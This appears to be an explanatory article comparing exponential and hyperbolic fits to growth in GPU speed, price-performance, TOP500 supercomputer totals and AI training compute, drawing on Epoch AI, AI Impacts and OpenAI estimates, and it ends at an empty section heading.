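# Growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency from 2013 to 2021, and whether hyperbolic trends can be extrapolated

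## Exponential and hyperbolic growth, and what is counted as computing capability

Computers have become faster and cheaper at a fairly steady pace for decades. Moore's law, the best-known description of this trend, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, made it in 1965 from a handful of data points and expected the pace to last at least ten years. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), it has lasted more than fifty. A quantity that keeps doubling in the same length of time grows exponentially.

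Between 2013 and 2021, the computation used to train AI models grew much faster than Moore's law. This growth may itself be speeding up, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In hyperbolic growth, the extreme case, doubling times shrink so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. No physical quantity can do that, but a hyperbola might still describe the past well and hold for some time into the future. Whether it does depends on what is measured and which other curves the hyperbola is compared with.

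### Four meanings of "computing capability"

Computing capability can mean the speed of a chip, the speed that a dollar buys, the computation used to train an AI model, or the computation needed for a given result.

Chip speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers store a floating-point number as a whole number times a power of a fixed base, roughly as scientists write large numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it differs from FLOP as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres. Writers often spell the two units inconsistently. Our World in Data uses FLOPS for a rate, while *Compute Trends Across Three Eras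 of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses FLOPs for a total.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has a top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of chips and AI models, estimates that the largest training run it knew of in July 2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 at top speed would take about 16,000 years to do that much computation.

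The "16-bit" matters because a chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but lets the chip process more numbers in the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the H100 is about 15 times faster in FP16 than in FP32, and the average gain across all the chips in the study with dedicated FP16 support was about eightfold. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain, or three doublings, equals about seven years of ordinary progress. Not all of the gain came from the shorter numbers, because the same chips also added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices. Still, a chart that switches from FP32 to FP16 halfway along will show a burst of growth that chip makers can repeat only a few times, because they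 can only reduce the number of bits so far.

These are peak speeds from manufacturers' specification sheets. AI training usually reaches somewhere between 20% and 70% of the peak.

Price-performance is the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys, after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI reports it as FLOP per dollar, dividing the number of operations a chip could do over an assumed two-year life by its release price. The two versions differ by a constant factor, so they grow at the same rate. Prices are the least reliable input, because buyers of large clusters negotiate in private and some chips, such as Google's TPUs, are only for rent. Epoch AI had to estimate the prices of rent-only chips from cloud prices, assuming a 40% profit margin.

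Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. It increases with faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI's central estimates of annual growth were 1.41 times for chip speed, 1.69 times for the number of chips and 1.53 times for the length of the run, compared with 4.2 times for training compute as a whole. Measured in doublings, faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth. Most of the rest came from developers using more chips and running them for longer.

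The fourth quantity, algorithmic efficiency, measures how little computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches an old one with a tenth of the FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is ten. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) connects algorithmic efficiency to the other quantities. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h represents price-performance. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. Therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), and an improvement in either function lowers the cost of reaching a given performance.

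Their example is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of at least 200. Price-performance that doubles every two years would explain a factor of four, which leaves a factor of fifty or more for better algorithms and anything else that lowered the cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites more recent estimates, in which price-performance grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3. A claim about how quickly "computing capability" doubles therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the four it refers to.

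### Exponential growth

A quantity y grows exponentially when its speed of growth is proportional to its size:

dy/dt = ky

The solution is y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the size at time zero. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k, and does not depend on the date or the size of y. For example, Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips at 16-bit precision rose by 36% a year, so k is ln 1.36, or about 0.31, and the doubling time is about 2.3 years.

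### Hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic growth needs one more constant, B, which is greater than zero:

dy/dt = ky^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives a proportional growth rate of ky^B, which rises as y rises, instead of the constant k from before. Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied this equation to world population in 1960. Others have since applied it to long economic and technological series.

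The solution takes a few lines, which Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, set as an exercise. Collect everything that contains y on one side, so that y^(−(1+B)) dy = k dt, and integrate:

−y^(−B)/B = kt + C

where C is a constant. Multiplying by −B gives y^(−B) = −B(kt + C). The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, so it must hit zero at some date, namely t = −C/k. Call that date T. The equation becomes y^(−B) = Bk(T − t), and therefore

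y = [Bk(T − t)]^(−1/B)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because the exponent is negative, y goes to infinity. T is the finite-time singularity. It is a property of the formula and is distinct from the "technological singularity", the idea that machines will one day improve themselves beyond human understanding. Setting t to zero gives T = y₀^(−B)/(Bk), so a larger starting size or a larger k makes T earlier.

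The doubling time follows from the same solution. Suppose y doubles over the next d years:

[Bk(T − t − d)]^(−1/B) = 2[Bk(T − t)]^(−1/B)

Raise both sides to the power −B and cancel Bk. What remains is T − t − d = 2^(−B)(T − t), or

d = (T − t)(1 − 2^(−B))

So the doubling time is always the same fraction of the time left before T. A chart of doubling time against date is a straight line that falls to zero at T.

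With B = 1 the fraction is one half. If growth starts 32 years before T, the first doubling takes 16 years, the next 8, then 4, 2 and 1. After 31 years y is 32 times its original size, and infinitely many doublings must fit into the one year that remains. According to ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013), world population behaved roughly like this during the second millennium, when each doubling took half as long as the previous one. Smaller values of B give a gentler acceleration. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for the world economy since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. As B approaches zero, this ratio approaches 100% and the hyperbola turns into an ordinary exponential. A hyperbola with a small B and a distant T is therefore very hard to tell apart from an exponential for a long time.

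### Three other curves

Growth is superexponential whenever its doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth is one example, and double exponential growth, such as y = e^(e^(bt)), is another. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially over time. It rises with the logarithm of y, rather than with a power of y as in hyperbolic growth. As a result, a double exponential is finite at every date, whereas a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

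A piecewise exponential consists of two or more exponential trends that meet at break dates. For example, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, and every 5.7 months for most models after that. At a break, the slope may change while the line stays connected (a kink), or the level may jump as well (a discontinuity). A piecewise exponential with a few well-placed kinks can closely match a hyperbola over the period it covers. The two give quite different forecasts, though, because the last exponential segment continues at a constant growth rate.

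The S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling K:

y = K/(1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

Here t₀ is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling, and τ sets how quickly the curve rises. The growth rate falls linearly as y increases. Well below the ceiling, this fall is too small to notice, so the curve looks exponential.

A logarithmic plot is the usual way to show all of these. Equal distances up its vertical axis represent equal multiples, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced.

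| Curve | Doubling time | Shape on a logarithmic plot | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | Straight line | No |
| Hyperbolic | Falls in a straight line to zero at T | Bends upward and becomes vertical at T | Yes |
| Double exponential | Shrinks but never reaches zero | Bends upward, never vertical | No |
| Piecewise exponential | Constant between breaks | Straight segments with corners or jumps | No |
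| Logistic | Nearly constant at first, then lengthens until doublings stop | Nearly straight, then flattens at the ceiling | No |

An upward bend on such a plot shows that growth is superexponential, but not which kind. If the horizontal axis instead shows the time remaining until T, also on a logarithmic scale, a hyperbola becomes a straight line with slope −1/B. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, draws the same economic series on ordinary, logarithmic and double-logarithmic axes, and only the last makes it nearly straight. However, one has to choose T before drawing the double-logarithmic chart. When B is 1, a simpler check is whether 1/y falls in a straight line over time. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) treats that as enough to identify a hyperbola, provided the data are good and cover a large range.

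### Fitting curves and comparing them

To fit an exponential, analysts usually take the logarithm of each value and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. An error of a factor of two then counts the same for a model that took 10^14 FLOP as for one that took 10^24. If they used the raw numbers, the largest few models would almost entirely determine the fit. To fit a hyperbola, they can choose a trial value of T, the date at which the curve becomes infinite, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of y against the logarithm of T − t. They repeat this with other values of T and keep the one that gives the smallest errors.

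A fair comparison of hyperbolic and exponential growth requires fitting both curves to the data in the same way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that a hyperbola fits these data better than an exponential, but had fitted the hyperbola to the raw values and the exponential to their logarithms. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* (gjm, 2025) fitted both curves the same way and found that the exponential fitted better on either scale. The contributor accepted the correction.

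A curve with more adjustable constants will nearly always fit a little better, whether or not it is closer to the truth. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for them:

BIC = −2 ln L + P ln N

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve, P is the number of parameters and N is the number of data points. A lower BIC is better. An exponential has two parameters for its shape (a level and a rate), a hyperbola has three, and an exponential with one kink has four. If the errors are normally distributed, an extra parameter lowers the BIC only when it cuts the sum of squared errors by more than about 4.5% with 100 data points, or about 21% with 10. By the rule of thumb in *The Nanohertz Gravitational Wave Astronomer* (2021), a difference in BIC of less than 2 is not worth mentioning, 2 to 6 is positive evidence, 6 to 10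 is strong and more than 10 is very strong.

The derivation of BIC in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes independent observations and drops terms that are negligible only when there are many observations. Training runs are not fully independent, because laboratories build on their own earlier models and on each other's. BIC also evaluates a curve only on existing data. On METR's data, gjm found that a double exponential looked almost identical to a plain exponential and that an S-curve fitted about as well by eye, although the double exponential predicts much faster future growth and the S-curve much slower. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also argues that these data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

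### Why 2013 to 2021

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over image recognition just as this period began. In 2012 the annual ImageNet competition was won by a network with 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on GPUs, which are chips designed for computer graphics that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that by 2013 the vast majority of entries used networks of the same family. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the number of entrants using GPUs rose from 4 in 2012 to 110 in 2014. From then on, AI researchers had a direct reason to care about the speed and price of these chips.

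The period ends with the first very large language models. In May 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, language models caught up with the most compute-intensive systems of any kind at about the same time.

Hyperbolic growth is easier to detect in quantities that doubled many times over the nine years. Chip speed doubled every 2.3 years, or about four times in total, while training compute doubled every 5.7 months, or about nineteen times. If both had grown hyperbolically with B = 0.1, the fourth doubling of chip speed would have taken about 81% as long as the first, a change that variation between chips could easily hide. The nineteenth doubling of training compute would have taken only 29% as long as the first, which would be much easier to detect.

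## The speed and price of chips and supercomputers

Chip makers calculate a chip's peak speed by multiplying its number of cores, the operations each core can do per cycle, and the cycles per second. Nvidia's Tesla K40, a datacentre GPU from 2013, had 2,880 cores running at 745 million cycles per second, according to AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). In each cycle a core could multiply two numbers and add a third, which counts as two operations. The peak was therefore 2,880 × 2 × 745 million, or about 4.3 trillion FLOP/s in FP32.

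Nvidia lists the A100, released in 2020, at 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. That is 4.5 times the speed of the K40, released six and a half years earlier, or one doubling every three years. In FP16, however, the A100's tensor cores reach 312 trillion FLOP/s, 73 times the K40's FP32 speed, or about one doubling a year. The K40 had no hardware for FP16, so a developer who switched both chip and precision could gain that much in peak speed. But a factor of 16 came from FP16 and tensor cores, which Nvidia could introduce only once.

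Even a comparison at equal precision is ambiguous, because the A100's tensor cores can also take in FP32 numbers, round them to roughly the precision of FP16 and multiply them at 156 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia calls this format TF32. If it counts as 32-bit arithmetic, the A100 is 36 times as fast as the K40 instead of 4.5 times.

### Price-performance from 2006 to 2021

Epoch AI merged two existing datasets of 223 and 413 GPUs and removed the duplicates. It also dropped GPUs released before 2006, because they lacked the features that let programmers use GPUs for general computing, and most of their data sheets gave no FLOP/s figure to check. This left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia.

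The study used FP32 because it had the most data in that format. Only 91 of the GPUs had both a price and an FP16 speed. Their price-performance doubled every 2.3 years, but the 95% interval ran from 1.69 to 3.62 years, so Epoch AI could not distinguish the FP16 trend from the FP32 one.

For all 470 chips, FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years. The difference implies that the typical GPU became about 2% more expensive each year. To check whether chips with known prices were unusual, Epoch AI also fitted the speeds of 1,848 GPUs, including those without known prices, and found nearly the same trend.

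Price-performance improved faster among the 26 GPUs in the dataset that AI researchers commonly used, doubling every 2.07 years, though the interval is wide, at 1.54 to 3.13 years. Part of this improvement probably came from researchers choosing better-value GPUs over time, since the older GPUs in this group offered middling value for money and the newer ones were among the best available. Among the 57 GPUs that offered the best value in some month, price-performance doubled more slowly, every 2.95 years. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three implausible.

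AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had found much slower progress. It collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020 from Passmark, a benchmarking site that seemed to take them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. It discarded the cheapest 5% in each short period, since these were often one-off bargains, and fitted a curve through the cheapest remaining prices. The price of an FP32 FLOP/s fell by about 13% a year, or tenfold in 17 years. A tenfold fall took about 10 years for FP16 and about 5 years for FP16 on tensor cores.

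"Huang's law" is far more optimistic. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. This describes speed and leaves out price. Moore's law also leaves out price. It is strictly about transistors, but Epoch AI converted it to a two-year doubling of FLOP/s for comparison.

| Estimate | Quantity | Doubling time (years) | Growth over eight years, as from 2013 to 2021 |
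|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, FP32 | FLOP/s per dollar | 5.1 | 3 times |
| AI Impacts, FP16 | FLOP/s per dollar | 3.0 | 6 times |
| Epoch AI, best value each month | FLOP/s per dollar | 2.95 | 6.6 times |
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | FLOP/s per dollar | 2.46 | 9.5 times |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in AI | FLOP/s per dollar | 2.07 | 15 times |
| Moore's law, applied to speed | FLOP/s | 2.0 | 16 times |
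| AI Impacts, FP16 on tensor cores | FLOP/s per dollar | 1.5 | 40 times |
| Huang's law | FLOP/s | 1.08 | 170 times |

The factor for tensor cores is hypothetical, because Nvidia only introduced them in 2017.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Differences in numerical precision explain the gap between AI Impacts' three figures. Designers must divide a chip's limited space between circuits for different kinds of arithmetic. In the late 2010s they gave more of it to FP16 and tensor cores, which made those operations cheaper very quickly. AI Impacts suggested that this may have been "catching up" rather than fundamental progress. If so, the five-year figure describes a reallocation of space that could not continue indefinitely.

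The tensor-core estimate also depends on very few chips. AI Impacts tracked the cheapest hardware at each date, so a new GPU affected the trend only when it set a record. Epoch AI objected that the estimate came from nine data points, few enough that one unusually good or bad product near either end can change the slope a lot. In FP32, by contrast, counting only record-setters slows the trend. Epoch AI's own doubling time lengthens from 2.46 to 2.95 years when it keeps only the best-value chips, which closes some of the gap with AI Impacts but by no means all of it.

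The rest of the FP32 gap comes partly from prices. When AI Impacts used manufacturers' release prices instead of market prices, a tenfold fall took 12.5 years rather than 17. When both series started in 2011, the release-price figure rose only to 13.5 years. Older GPUs had become cheaper by early 2011, so the best market price was already somewhat below the best release price, which left the market series with a smaller fall afterwards. Cryptocurrency miners pushed prices up in 2017, but this explains little of the gap, because the tenfold fall still takes about 16 years using only data up to the end of 2016.

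The right price to use depends on the buyer. Market prices are closer to what a hobbyist or small laboratory paid. AI Impacts acknowledged that they are a poorer guide to what a company paid when it negotiated for thousands of datacentre chips.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason Huang's law differs. In a version that Nvidia presented in 2024, AI computing speed grows a thousandfold in eight years. That version starts with the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, and ends with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion in FP4 with "sparsity", a mode that doubles the peak speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero.

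Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the move from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four of the thousandfold speedup, and sparsity accounts for another factor of two. The remaining factor of about 130 is still impressive, but it includes the arrival of tensor cores and the move from one piece of silicon per GPU to two. The number of bits can be halved only twice more, from four to two and then to one.

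### Faster datacentre chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They left out gaming cards because they wanted a trend for the chips that do most AI work. Speed grew by 62% a year in FP16 (doubling every 1.43 years) and 51% a year in FP32 (doubling every 1.67 years). Epoch AI's studies of AI hardware found growth of only 36% and 28% a year.

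Epoch AI covered about 170 devices from several makers, some of them little used, and kept tensor cores separate from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both types of core in one series and used whichever was faster, reasoning that the two types compete for the same space on the chip. They also counted TF32 as FP32. For chips from before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware, they used the FP32 speed as the FP16 speed.

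All of this is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much faster AI work could run, but it means the FP16 series contains a large step in 2016 and 2017, when 16-bit hardware and tensor cores arrived. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate the combined boost at roughly tenfold. Removing that step from 18 years of growth at 62% a year would leave about 43% a year, much nearer to Epoch AI's 36%. This calculation is rough because a fitted trend does not depend only on its endpoints, but it suggests that most of the disagreement is about whether to count the step.

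The studies agree better on price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's corresponding figure was 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite Baily and others, who used a broad range of GPUs without tensor cores and found that the cost of computing fell by about 24% a year, which also means that speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. The older study of 470 GPUs found a doubling time of 2.46 years. These samples overlap and none of the price data are very good (Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their chips for lack of a price), but 2.5 years looks like a solid estimate for FP32. FP16 speed per dollar grew faster in Nvidia's datacentre range, by 41% a year.

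Chip speed grew faster than speed per dollar because release prices doubled about every five years. Power consumption also rose, particularly for the fastest model of each year, which went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Part of the growth in speed therefore came from larger chips that used more power.

A newer analysis by Epoch AI estimates the performance per dollar of the AI chips that customers bought. It covers 24 chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and weights each by how much customers spent on it each quarter. To account for differences in precision, it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and doubled every 1.7 years.

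This is faster than the estimates for 2006 to 2021, but the figures are only roughly comparable. Spending-weighted averages depend on what customers buy as well as on what chip makers offer. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and Epoch AI priced these at what the companies paid their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper than Nvidia's. The period is also short, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as most spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

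A new generation of chips replaced an old one during these twelve quarters, which probably explains why growth could easily look superexponential to someone who fitted curves to this period alone. The pace looks steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, sold in 2025, was about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which again implies a doubling every 1.7 years.

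None of the estimates for 2006 to 2021 is evidence of hyperbolic growth, since each comes from fitting a single exponential. Price-performance seems to have grown more slowly than in earlier decades. AI Impacts reported in 2017 that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, a doubling time of 1.2 years, although that trend came from somewhat different measures. It found no sign of further slowing within the recent data, from 2011 to 2017. Ray Kurzweil's plot of price-performance covers a much longer period and needs separate treatment.

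### Memory has not kept up

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them, and peak FLOP/s does not account for this step. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth (data delivered per second) of the memory attached to Nvidia's datacentre GPUs doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates bandwidth grows about fivefold in eight years, while FP16 speed grows almost fiftyfold.

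The gap would have been wider without a change in memory technology. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the processor. Its first chips with this memory could move more than twice as much data per second as the best of the previous generation.

The ratio of FP16 speed to bandwidth rose by 32.5% a year, or tenfold in a little over eight years. To use a new chip fully, a program must do about ten times as many operations on each number it fetches as was needed eight years earlier. Programs that multiply large matrices can do this because they use each number many times, which is one reason AI has benefited so much from GPUs. In work that uses each number only once or twice, the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time, and the practical gain is closer to the growth in bandwidth.

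### Supercomputers slowed down around 2013

Supercomputer speeds provide a check on the specification sheets because they are measured on working machines. Since 1993, the TOP500 project has published a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. It ranks them by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers (FP64), using a program called High Performance Linpack. The test has stayed much the same for over thirty years.

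Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines slowed around 2013. Their speed rose 81% in a year, from 123 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) in June 2012 to 223 in June 2013, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2013). Over the next twelve months it grew by only 23%, to 274, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) noted growth at "historical low values" for the second list in a row. Single-year figures can mislead, though, because about a third of the increase up to June 2013 came from one Chinese machine, Tianhe-2.

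Longer periods show the same change more reliably. The total started at 1.17 trillion FLOP/s, according to a chart in Strohmaier's *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking* (2021). It then grew by an average of 84% a year until June 2013, doubling about every 14 months. From November 2013 to November 2021, it rose twelvefold, from 250 petaFLOP/s to the 3,040 petaFLOP/s reported in TOP500's *Highlights* (2021). That is 37% a year, or a doubling every 27 months.

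The slowdown began earlier at the bottom of the list, where the speed of the machine in 500th place grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 but by 55% a year from 2008 to 2014. Strohmaier, one of the list's compilers, explained how the total could keep growing for another five years. Owners had less reason to upgrade, so they kept their machines for longer. With the same annual budget and fewer purchases, they could spend more on each machine, and these bigger machines temporarily hid the slowdown. Feldman (2017) wrote in *TOP500 Meanderings* that by 2017 the average machine stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008. Feldman blamed slower progress in chips and the difficulty of supplying enough electricity, but acknowledged that nobody had identified a definite cause.

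Growth has since recovered somewhat. The total reached 19,570 petaFLOP/s by November 2026, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). This implies growth of 45% a year since November 2021, or a doubling every 22 months. The doubling time therefore rose from 14 months to 27 and then fell to 22, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would have shrunk throughout.

The recovery is also confined to the largest machines. The speed needed to get onto the list rose by only about 12% a year over the same five years. In June 2026 the top five machines made up 39% of the list's total speed, based on the results in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). One of the five, China's LineShine, was new and accounted for more than half of the increase in the total since the previous list.

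It is doubtful how far these trends apply to AI, because the TOP500 list measures FP64 speed and AI does not need FP64. Nvidia has been giving FP64 less and less space on its chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP64 speed of its best GPUs peaked in 2022 and then fell. TOP500 also publishes results for a second test, in which computers do most of the arithmetic at lower precision and then correct the answer until it is as accurate as with FP64. In June 2021 a machine built from A100s was 9.9 times as fast on this test as on the ordinary one. In June 2026 the ratio was 24.4 for a SoftBank machine with Nvidia's B200 chips, but only 3.6 for LineShine, which has no GPUs. As a result, LineShine came first on the ordinary test and fourth on the second.

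A third test, HPCG, makes computers fetch a lot of data for each operation, and scores are much lower. LineShine leads this ranking too, but its 22 petaFLOP/s is 1% of its speed on the ordinary test. Japan's Fugaku, which led the list in 2021, reaches 3.6% of its ordinary speed. In June 2026 it was third on HPCG, behind two machines that are four or five times as fast in the main ranking, where Fugaku was ninth.

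The list also omits a growing share of the world's computers. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Chip sales were booming at the time. 翁 reports that TOP500's organisers believe much of the new hardware is going into large AI clusters instead of traditional supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips installed worldwide now have the computing power of more than 15 million H100s.

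## The computation used to train AI models

Developers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, so researchers usually have to estimate it. They either count the operations the model requires or work from the number of chips and the length of the run.

### Counting operations or chip-hours

When a neural network processes a training example, each connection in the network performs one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. The network then works backwards from its error to find out how to adjust each connection, and this takes about twice as much computation again. Training therefore takes about six FLOP per connection for each example:

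training compute ≈ 6 × connections × examples × passes through the data

In a language model, the connections are roughly the parameters, and the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's database, calculates the training computation for the first Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, so with the backward pass the total is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut of multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is too high because 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers and need almost no arithmetic. These tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters in larger models.

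The hardware method uses a different product:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI reported that Image GPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures, took about 2,500 V100-days to train. The V100 is an Nvidia datacentre GPU with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Assuming the run used FP16 and had 30% utilisation, it took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% utilisation typical of large runs, while Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%.

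The two methods agree fairly well where both can be used. For AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP from counting operations and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP from hardware. For a Google experiment that trained 12,800 small networks, the figures are 1.9 × 10^21 and 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

When a developer discloses neither a model's design nor its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It recommends excluding these estimates from studies of how compute affects scores, because they are themselves derived from scores.

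Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as confident, likely or speculative, with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively in either direction. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because the details come from second-hand reports. The central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the interval runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26.

Such errors affect growth rates less. A threefold error at one end of an eight-year trend changes the annual growth factor by only about 15%, and random errors in many models partly cancel. An error that drifts over time would still bias the growth rate. For example, researchers who assume that utilisation is constant will underestimate growth if it has been rising. Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilisation rose by about 10% a year in the 22 models for which it had figures.

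All these estimates cover only the final training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run alone.

### From 3.4 months to six

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first widely cited growth estimate in May 2018. They found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

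OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results in its sample used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs, but adding more brought diminishing returns. New methods, including training on much larger batches of examples, then raised that limit. In a later addendum, OpenAI covered systems back to 1959 and found that the computation used in training had doubled about every two years until 2012.

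The 3.4-month figure came from only 15 systems, which OpenAI had chosen partly because they used a lot of computation for their time. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* pointed out that the figure describes growth in computation at the best-funded projects, not in what a typical researcher could use. The figure also soon looked out of date. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov extended the data in 2021 and found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, from two and a half years earlier. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled.

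Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, mostly from papers that were highly cited, historically important or better than anything before them at some task. They divided the history of training compute into three eras:

| Era | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
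| Very large models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The first boundary, at the start of the deep learning era, is fairly well supported. Growth sped up without any visible jump, and starting the era in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changes the result. The case for treating very large models as a separate group is weaker. The group begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, and the models in it used 10 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same date. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these models by eye, then found a statistical threshold that selected the same ones. Looser thresholds enlarged the group from 20 models to 32 but lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. They still said they were not confident in the distinction.

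Their data also reproduce the OpenAI result. Training computation doubled every 3.7 months across the 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. The two studies therefore disagree because they cover different periods and group the models differently, not because they estimate the computation of individual models differently.

By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates. It found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). At that rate compute doubles every 5.9 months, which is close to the 2022 result. Data from after February 2022 gave a factor of 4.4 a year, but the interval was so wide (1.5 to 11.8) that these data are weak evidence on their own.

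### Frontier models and the AlphaGo problem

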